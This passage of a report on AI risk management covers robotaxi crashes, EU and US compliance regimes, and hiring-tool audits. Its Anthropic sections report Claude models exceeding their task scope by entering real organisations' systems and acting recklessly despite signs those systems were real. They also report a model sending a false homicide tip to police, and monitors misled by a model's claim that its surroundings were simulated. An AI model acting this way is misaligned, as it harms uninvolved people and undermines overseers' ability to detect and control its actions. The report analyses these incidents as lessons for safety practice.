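A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them as belonging to a person.

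Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so an analysis that looked only for broken parts would have missed this danger. The pull-over manoeuvre was a safety measure, meant to bring the taxi to a stable stop away from traffic. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman suggests that Cruise may have had its taxis pull over immediately because they had drawn heavy criticism for blocking roads. If so, Cruise's attempt to keep roads clear created a more serious danger.

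Quinn Emanuel stressed that the crash would not have happened without the human driver, who fled. Koopman accepts this but points out that the taxi had sped up while the woman was on the crosswalk in front of it, although California's road rules require drivers to slow down. The taxi could also have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Developers have to expect other people's mistakes, which are a normal part of traffic.

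It is less clear what Cruise had assessed before the crash, because neither report examines its safety engineering and Cruise published the technical one with redactions. In internal discussions afterward, staff called the sequence "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Few teams would have written down that exact sequence, but a person can end up under a car after a collision in many ways. A team could cover most of them with one rule that the car stays where it is until someone has confirmed that nobody is underneath. A stopped taxi can block an ambulance, but in this case a wait of a few seconds would have given the remote staff a chance to intervene.

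Cruise's response was also poor. It kept its other taxis on the road, and its chief executive described the crash as an "extremely rare event". More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next day, yet the company left this, the most serious part of the incident, out of its first two reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The reports still met the deadlines for reporting a serious incident. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and in November the company recalled 950 vehicles.

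Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, so the company's failings may have been worse than described here.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

A stopped school bus with flashing red lights is one of the most foreseeable scenarios on an American road. Drivers generally have to stop for it because children may be crossing.

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped school bus. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that a defect could make cars pass a bus after slowing down or stopping for it. Because the cars did react to school buses, Waymo had almost certainly listed stopped buses as a scenario, and the fault was in how the cars behaved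 after that first reaction.

Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, as Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. The filing mentioned no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query…*

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the update had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo says it has received no school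 bus citations since March.

The update may still have helped despite these figures. NHTSA may have counted incidents over a longer period after the update than before it, and Waymo's cars may have met more school buses in that time. To find out whether the update helped, NHTSA would have to compare the number of violations with how many stopped buses the cars encountered. The lack of citations is weak evidence too, because someone has to see and report a violation, and schools close for much of the summer.

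The case does show that a fault can persist after a recall. Waymo knew the exact scenario, had video of it and had strong reasons to get the update right, but its cars still passed stopped buses afterwards. A company that corrects a fault should set a target for the repaired version and keep measuring until it has enough cases to judge whether the target has been met. For the hiring tool, this would mean rereading CVs in the problem layout for months after the parser is repaired.

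### Waymo's crash rate and human drivers'

Despite these cases, the best evidence suggests that Waymo's driverless cars are less dangerous than human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, a peer-reviewed study in the journal Traffic Injury Prevention, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crashes involving Waymo cars with no one at the wheel, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas.

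Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had significantly fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. The researchers work for Waymo, but they took its crash data from reports that companies must send to NHTSA.

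The study covers too few miles to compare deaths. Human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths over the same distance, at the US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used to calculate how far driverless cars must drive to prove their safety. We could therefore learn very little from a result of zero or one death.

It also cannot be used to answer the question about school buses, because it ended before the Atlanta video and because passing a bus without hitting anyone does not count as a crash. A car can be much safer than human drivers on average and still expose children to a risk that its developer should have removed. Human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally, so the children may or may not be worse off than before.

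Waymo's low crash rate may partly reflect good risk management, but it may also reflect better sensors, careful choice of routes or the absence of drunk or sleepy drivers. The study compares the finished product with human drivers, so it can't separate these causes.

### Tests that reached real systems

The best-documented failures of AI agents in 2026 are those the AI developer Anthropic found when it examined its own Claude models. These models were not necessarily high-risk under the AI Act, which classifies systems by their product or intended purpose, not by how independently they can act.

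Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' computer systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to run in a simulation without internet access, and the models were told this in their instructions, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests left the internet connection open.

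Several protections depended on the simulation being sealed. Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards it adds to released versions, which would have been reasonable if the models could not have reached real systems. The false statement in the instructions may also have led the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every connection beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped it find the mistake sooner.

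Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It had changed its mind by September, after it analysed them more closely and found that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though one stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

Assessment before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never run a security test in which the model saw mixed evidence about whether its environment was real and could not solve the task within its permitted scope. When Anthropic later built such a test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The company is unsure how well these results carry over to real use, but they suggest that running such a test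 earlier could have revealed the problem.

A sealed simulation would have prevented these incidents but would not have corrected the models' behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in a separate test of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

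The incidents also show how long failures can go unnoticed. The earliest of the three dated from April, but Anthropic began looking for such cases only on 23 July, two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic found all three by the next day. Neither of the two affected organisations it could reach had noticed anything. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed.

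Anthropic therefore had the evidence for months before anyone looked at it. A monitoring plan that only requires a company to keep logs would not have shortened the delay. The plan would also need to specify who reads the logs, how soon, and what to look for.

Anthropic tested new monitors that search a model's written reasoning for reckless behaviour after the event. These would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated statement that its surroundings were simulated. Other monitors, which block actions while a model is working, reliably caught such behaviour.

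### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July 2026, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

The tip was marked as spam and never went to the police. The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*), 81 days after the model submitted it. Anthropic itself took more than two months to find out (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*).

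The failed assumption seems to have been that practice on live web pages was harmless, or that the model would stop before sending anything sensitive. But a form submitted on a real website has the same effect whether or not the sender is practising. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. In Philadelphia, the impact was minimal partly because of spam filtering that was not one of Anthropic's safeguards. A more convincing tip might have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

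Law enforcement is one of the AI Act's eight high-risk areas, but that category covers only systems meant for use by the police or on their behalf. A general-purpose model that happens to send the police false information would not become high-risk for that reason. A legal duty limited to high-risk systems can therefore fail to cover harm in the areas that lawmakers considered most sensitive.

### How each failure got past the assessment

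The table sorts these cases by the same five ways past a plan as the medical ones.

| Case | What the developer knew beforehand | Likeliest way past the assessment | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's car hit a pedestrian | People cross between junctions, and some operators used their phones | Control did not work | Uber may also have underrated the risk; it had no formal safety plan that would show this |
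| Cruise's taxi dragged a pedestrian | Taxis that stop in traffic cause problems | Not listed | Engineers may have considered a person under the car and thought it too unlikely |
| Waymo's cars kept passing school buses | The exact scenario, at the latest from October 2025 | Control did not work | NHTSA had not yet decided whether the update was adequate |
| Anthropic's models entered real systems | The models could attack computers, so tests needed isolation | Control did not work | The models' disregard for signs that the systems were real was a second failure, which no test had covered |
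| A model sent the police a false tip | The model could act on live web pages | Not listed | Anthropic may have foreseen unwanted submissions and underrated them |

In three of the five cases, the developer knew of the danger and relied on a control that failed: an attentive operator, a software update or a sealed simulation. A longer list of scenarios would not have helped much in those cases. Uber needed to check whether its operators were watching the road, and Anthropic needed to check whether the simulation was sealed. Five public cases are too few to show how common each kind of failure is, and a danger nobody has listed may also be harder for outsiders to notice.

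Uber's car and Anthropic's models caused harm during tests. The pedestrian in Tempe and the organisations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part. A risk management plan therefore has to treat testing as a separate source of harm, list scenarios for it, set limits on it and name a person who can stop it. For the hiring tool, this applies most to the trial stage, when recruiters first see the scores of real applicants.

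## How to check a plan, and whether required plans are carried out

For most stand-alone high-risk systems in the EU, nobody outside the provider has to read the risk management file before release. The provider checks its own work, signs a declaration that the system meets the requirements and starts selling it. If the provider skipped part of its plan, an authority may find out only by asking for the file later.

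### Who does the checking

The formal check before release is the conformity assessment, for which Buscemi and colleagues describe two procedures. Under internal control, the provider compares its own documents and procedures with the legal requirements. In the other, a notified body makes this comparison. Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states have authorised to assess products.

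| Kind of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education, policing and the other listed areas, except biometrics | The provider |
| Biometrics | The provider, if it fully follows harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Usually the notified body that already checks the product |

The hiring tool's company therefore assesses itself. It must keep the technical documentation for ten years. An authority can demand this documentation and the logs the company holds, but must give its reasons. Rejected applicants have no right to see the documentation, but anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the authority.

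### What a breach can cost

A provider that neglects its risk management duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

Suppose the hiring tool's company is small and has a turnover of €20 million a year. Its maximum fine for neglecting Article 9 is 3% of that, or €600,000. If it has a 1 in 50 chance each year of being caught and fined the maximum, the expected cost is:

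€600,000 / 50 = €12,000 a year

A second reading of the applications closest to the cut-off would cost €150,000 a year, so the fine alone gives the company little reason to pay for it. But an authority can also order a provider to take a system off the market. If the company had the same 1 in 50 chance of losing a year's turnover, the expected cost would be €400,000. The threat of withdrawal may therefore matter more than the fine, as long as authorities check often enough for companies to take it seriously.

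### How to read a plan

An inspector, an employer thinking of buying the tool or the company's own auditor can learn a lot from a few warning signs.

| Warning sign | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| The acceptance criteria have a later date than the test results | What were the limits before the test, and who changed them? |
| Nobody has added a scenario since release | Who reads employers' reports and rereads rejected applications, and what have they found? |
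| Every residual risk is just under its limit | How wide is the range around each estimate, and did anyone split a large hazard into smaller ones? |
| The main controls rest on the user's attention | How many deliberately planted errors did users catch? |
| Several entries use the same sentence | What exactly could go wrong in this case, and for whom? |

None of these signs proves that the plan is bad. For example, a team might stop adding measures as soon as each hazard meets its limit, which would leave many estimates just below their limits. The reviewer can add up the estimates to check that the total also meets the overall limit.

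Controls that depend on people's attention are especially suspect when an organisation is short of staff. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department described the situation there in those terms. A file that assumes careful human review may be accurate when the team writes it but wrong a year later, if the employer has since cut its personnel department.

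The reviewer should also follow one harm through the whole file. The hiring tool's estimate of 40 misread CVs a year assumes that applicants correct nine out of ten parsing errors, so the reviewer can ask for the trial that produced that figure. If applicants in fact correct only half of the errors, the result is:

2,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 200

The reviewer can also start with a recent complaint from an employer and look for it in the file. If the company repaired the fault but never recorded the scenario, its developers are probably solving problems without using the risk management system.

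### Bias audits in New York City

No one can yet measure compliance with Article 9, because the duty has not taken effect. New York City's Local Law 144 offers an early comparison. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for racial and sex bias, publish a summary and notify candidates. It does not require a risk management plan or ban tools that do badly in the audit.

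In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for employers' audit reports and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have sent their notices by email. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or lets it override other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its decisions. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the companies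 that comply but not those that don't.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined the quality of all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. The central figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares groups' chances of selection. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

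About half of the audits (53%) contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The true results could be worse, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Up to 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. The share would be 28% if those applicants resembled the others.

Some audits could not have detected bias. Auditors may use test data when they have too few real applications, and in at least one case they generated applicants' scores with a random number function. An audit based on random scores meets a formal duty to produce numbers, but those numbers don't measure anything about the tool. Reviewers of a risk management file should therefore ask where the test data came from before looking at the results.

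Published audits may also show better results than unpublished ones. In interviews that Wright and colleagues cite, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a low ratio could help rejected applicants sue, while the city's fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, and applies only if the city acts.

### The comptroller's audit of enforcement

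New York City seldom enforced its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. The auditors made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the responsible agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

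Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. They work for DCI, a consulting firm that sells such bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. They also report that the agency saw no evidence of widespread violations and said it lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. The agency fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, but declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

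Relying on complaints works poorly for hiring software. A restaurant customer can spot an overcharge on the bill, but an applicant cannot tell from a rejection whether a tool was involved, let alone whether anyone audited it. European authorities have stronger powers to demand documents, but they will have the same problem if they wait for applicants to complain.

### US federal agencies and high-impact AI

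The US government's rules for its own AI are a closer parallel to Article 9. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (April 2025), requires agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to high-impact AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that cannot adequately reduce the risks must stop using the system.

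The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training and a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to put them in place. When the deadline passed on 3 April 2026, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done, for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The answers varied widely:

- The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short.
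- The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others out of deployment.
- NASA said its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.
- The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, so the practices no longer applied to them.
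- Homeland Security, Justice and three other departments had published no update and did not answer.

Federal agencies describe their AI in a public inventory. In the 2025 inventory, more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk measures, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The figure may leave out updates that agencies published around the deadline. Whether a field is filled in also doesn't prove whether anyone did the work.

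*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) matched agencies' entries for the same systems in the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 were no longer in the top category in 2025, so agencies did not have to answer most of the questions about risk for them. Agencies had moved 28 of the 44 straight to "not high-impact". They did not have to explain this change, and 18 of the 28 entries gave no explanation.

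The other 16 went into a category for uses that seem high-impact but, in the agency's view, are not. Agencies had to justify each entry in that category. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, and that sentence repeats the official definition. One tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend appeared twice in the 2025 inventory. One office in the department classed it as high-impact and another did not.

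Some high-impact entries were just as empty. Of the deployed ones, 45% left the question about possible harms blank, and nearly all of those came from Veterans Affairs. Only 18% reported that the agency had set up training for the system's operators. Homeland Security was already using a résumé-screening tool when it wrote that the impact assessment would identify the potential impacts. A company that deployed a system this way under Article 9 would have skipped identifying the risks, which all the other steps depend on.

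Criticism continued after the deadline. In September, a watchdog called on the Small Business Administration to better classify its high-impact AI uses (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026). The agency's inventory listed no such uses. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that Homeland Security has failed to meet even the current administration's minimal transparency standards.

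The high-impact category may also be getting narrower for hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the US government's personnel agency has advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact. In the EU, a tool that scores applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final decision. In both places, the easiest way to avoid the requirements is to argue that the system falls outside the category, so a reviewer should read the classification before the plan.

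### Why require plans at all

Lawmakers could tell companies exactly which safeguards to use, or set a limit on harm and let companies decide how to meet it. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described a third approach, which is to require each company to study its own risks and plan how to reduce them. They explained that this makes sense when companies differ too much for one technical rule to suit them all and the authority cannot easily measure the harm. Each company knows its own product best and can choose the cheapest remedy that works.

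Hiring software fits this description well. A rule about parsers would be useless for a tool that analyses video interviews, and authorities cannot count wrongful rejections from outside. But as Coglianese and Lazer recognised, the features that justify a planning duty also make it hard to enforce. An authority that cannot measure the harm will struggle to tell whether a well-written plan is a good one, and the company has little reason to look for problems that would be expensive to fix.

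Critics conclude that such plans turn into paperwork. The federal inventories support this view, since 32 identical sentences are unlikely to have come from 32 separate assessments. But the inventories show only what agencies reported. To learn whether required plans make systems safer, researchers need to compare outcomes with and without the requirement.

### Evidence from pollution planning

The best such comparison comes from factories. In the early 1990s, 14 US states began to require factories that used toxic chemicals to review their production and plan how to reduce pollution. Most of these states did not require factories to carry out the plans. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) used differences between states to estimate the laws' effect, comparing how toxic releases changed at factories with and without the planning requirement. This design can separate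 the laws' effect from national trends that reached all factories, such as cleaner technology.

Releases fell by roughly 30% more at plants with a planning duty, but the effect lasted only about six years after a state introduced its law. Plants may have run out of cheap improvements, in which case the duty achieved its purpose, or managers may have started copying the previous plan. The difference matters for AI because copying is a failure that authorities could prevent by checking updates to plans.

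A second study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, also compares states that acted at different times and finds strong evidence that pollution-prevention programmes can affect toxic releases. It covers a range of programmes and a 1990 federal law, so it is less direct evidence on compulsory planning.

These results are evidence that planning duties can have some effect, but they are weaker evidence that Article 9 will work. A plant that wastes less of a chemical also buys less of it, so a manager who follows the plan may save money. The hiring tool's company saves nothing by preventing a wrongful rejection, because the applicant bears the loss. The plants also had to report their releases every year in a public register, which let neighbours and journalists compare them. Nobody publishes the number of qualified applicants that each hiring tool rejects. To get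 similar results for AI, authorities will probably have to require both a plan and a published measure of harm, such as the error rate in a random sample of rejected applications.

### Openness about the standards

If CEN and CENELEC settle for vague technical standards, a company could follow them and still have a poor plan. This is one reason to support the European Ombudsman's November 2026 request for more openness about how the standards are written, though the request does not bind the Commission.

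More openness about how requirements are drafted would help reviewers as well as the public. An inspector who knows why the drafters chose a requirement, and which stricter versions they rejected, can better judge whether a company has met its purpose. Openness would also let applicants' organisations object before the text is final. Because companies may speak less freely in public about their products' weaknesses, the drafters could publish drafts and the reasons for decisions without naming who said what.

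### Colorado's change of course

Colorado dropped its requirement for AI risk management before it took effect. Its 2024 AI law, the first comprehensive one in any US state, would have required companies to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of high-risk systems. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a law that replaces those duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* describes the new duties, which are due to begin on 1 January 2027. When Polis signed, a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could still have delayed them.

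Under the new law, an employer must tell applicants if it uses an automated tool that materially influences its decision. If the employer rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's part in it. The applicant can have wrong data corrected and ask for a human review, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained and have the power to overturn the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the tool. Developers must still tell their customers about known limitations and risks.

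Supporters of the change saw the old law as too complicated and expensive. Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it in 2024, industry lobbied against it, and xAI sued to stop it. Supporters can also point to the federal inventories, because an assessment that nobody reads helps applicants less than a person who reopens their case.

The case for keeping the old duties is that people can use their individual rights only after they have lost an opportunity. A rejected applicant can correct a missing job on her CV, but she cannot see that the tool marks down all foreign diplomas. A developer that has to disclose only the limitations it knows about also has less reason to look for others. Many people will never ask for a review. New York's experience suggests that a right to complain does little if people don't know when to use it, though Colorado's individual notices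 should help them know.

Colorado's new law requires something close to rereading applications on request, the cheapest measure the hiring tool's company considered. In the invented figures, that measure still left 40 serious wrongful rejections a year, and the law does not require anyone to look for their causes.
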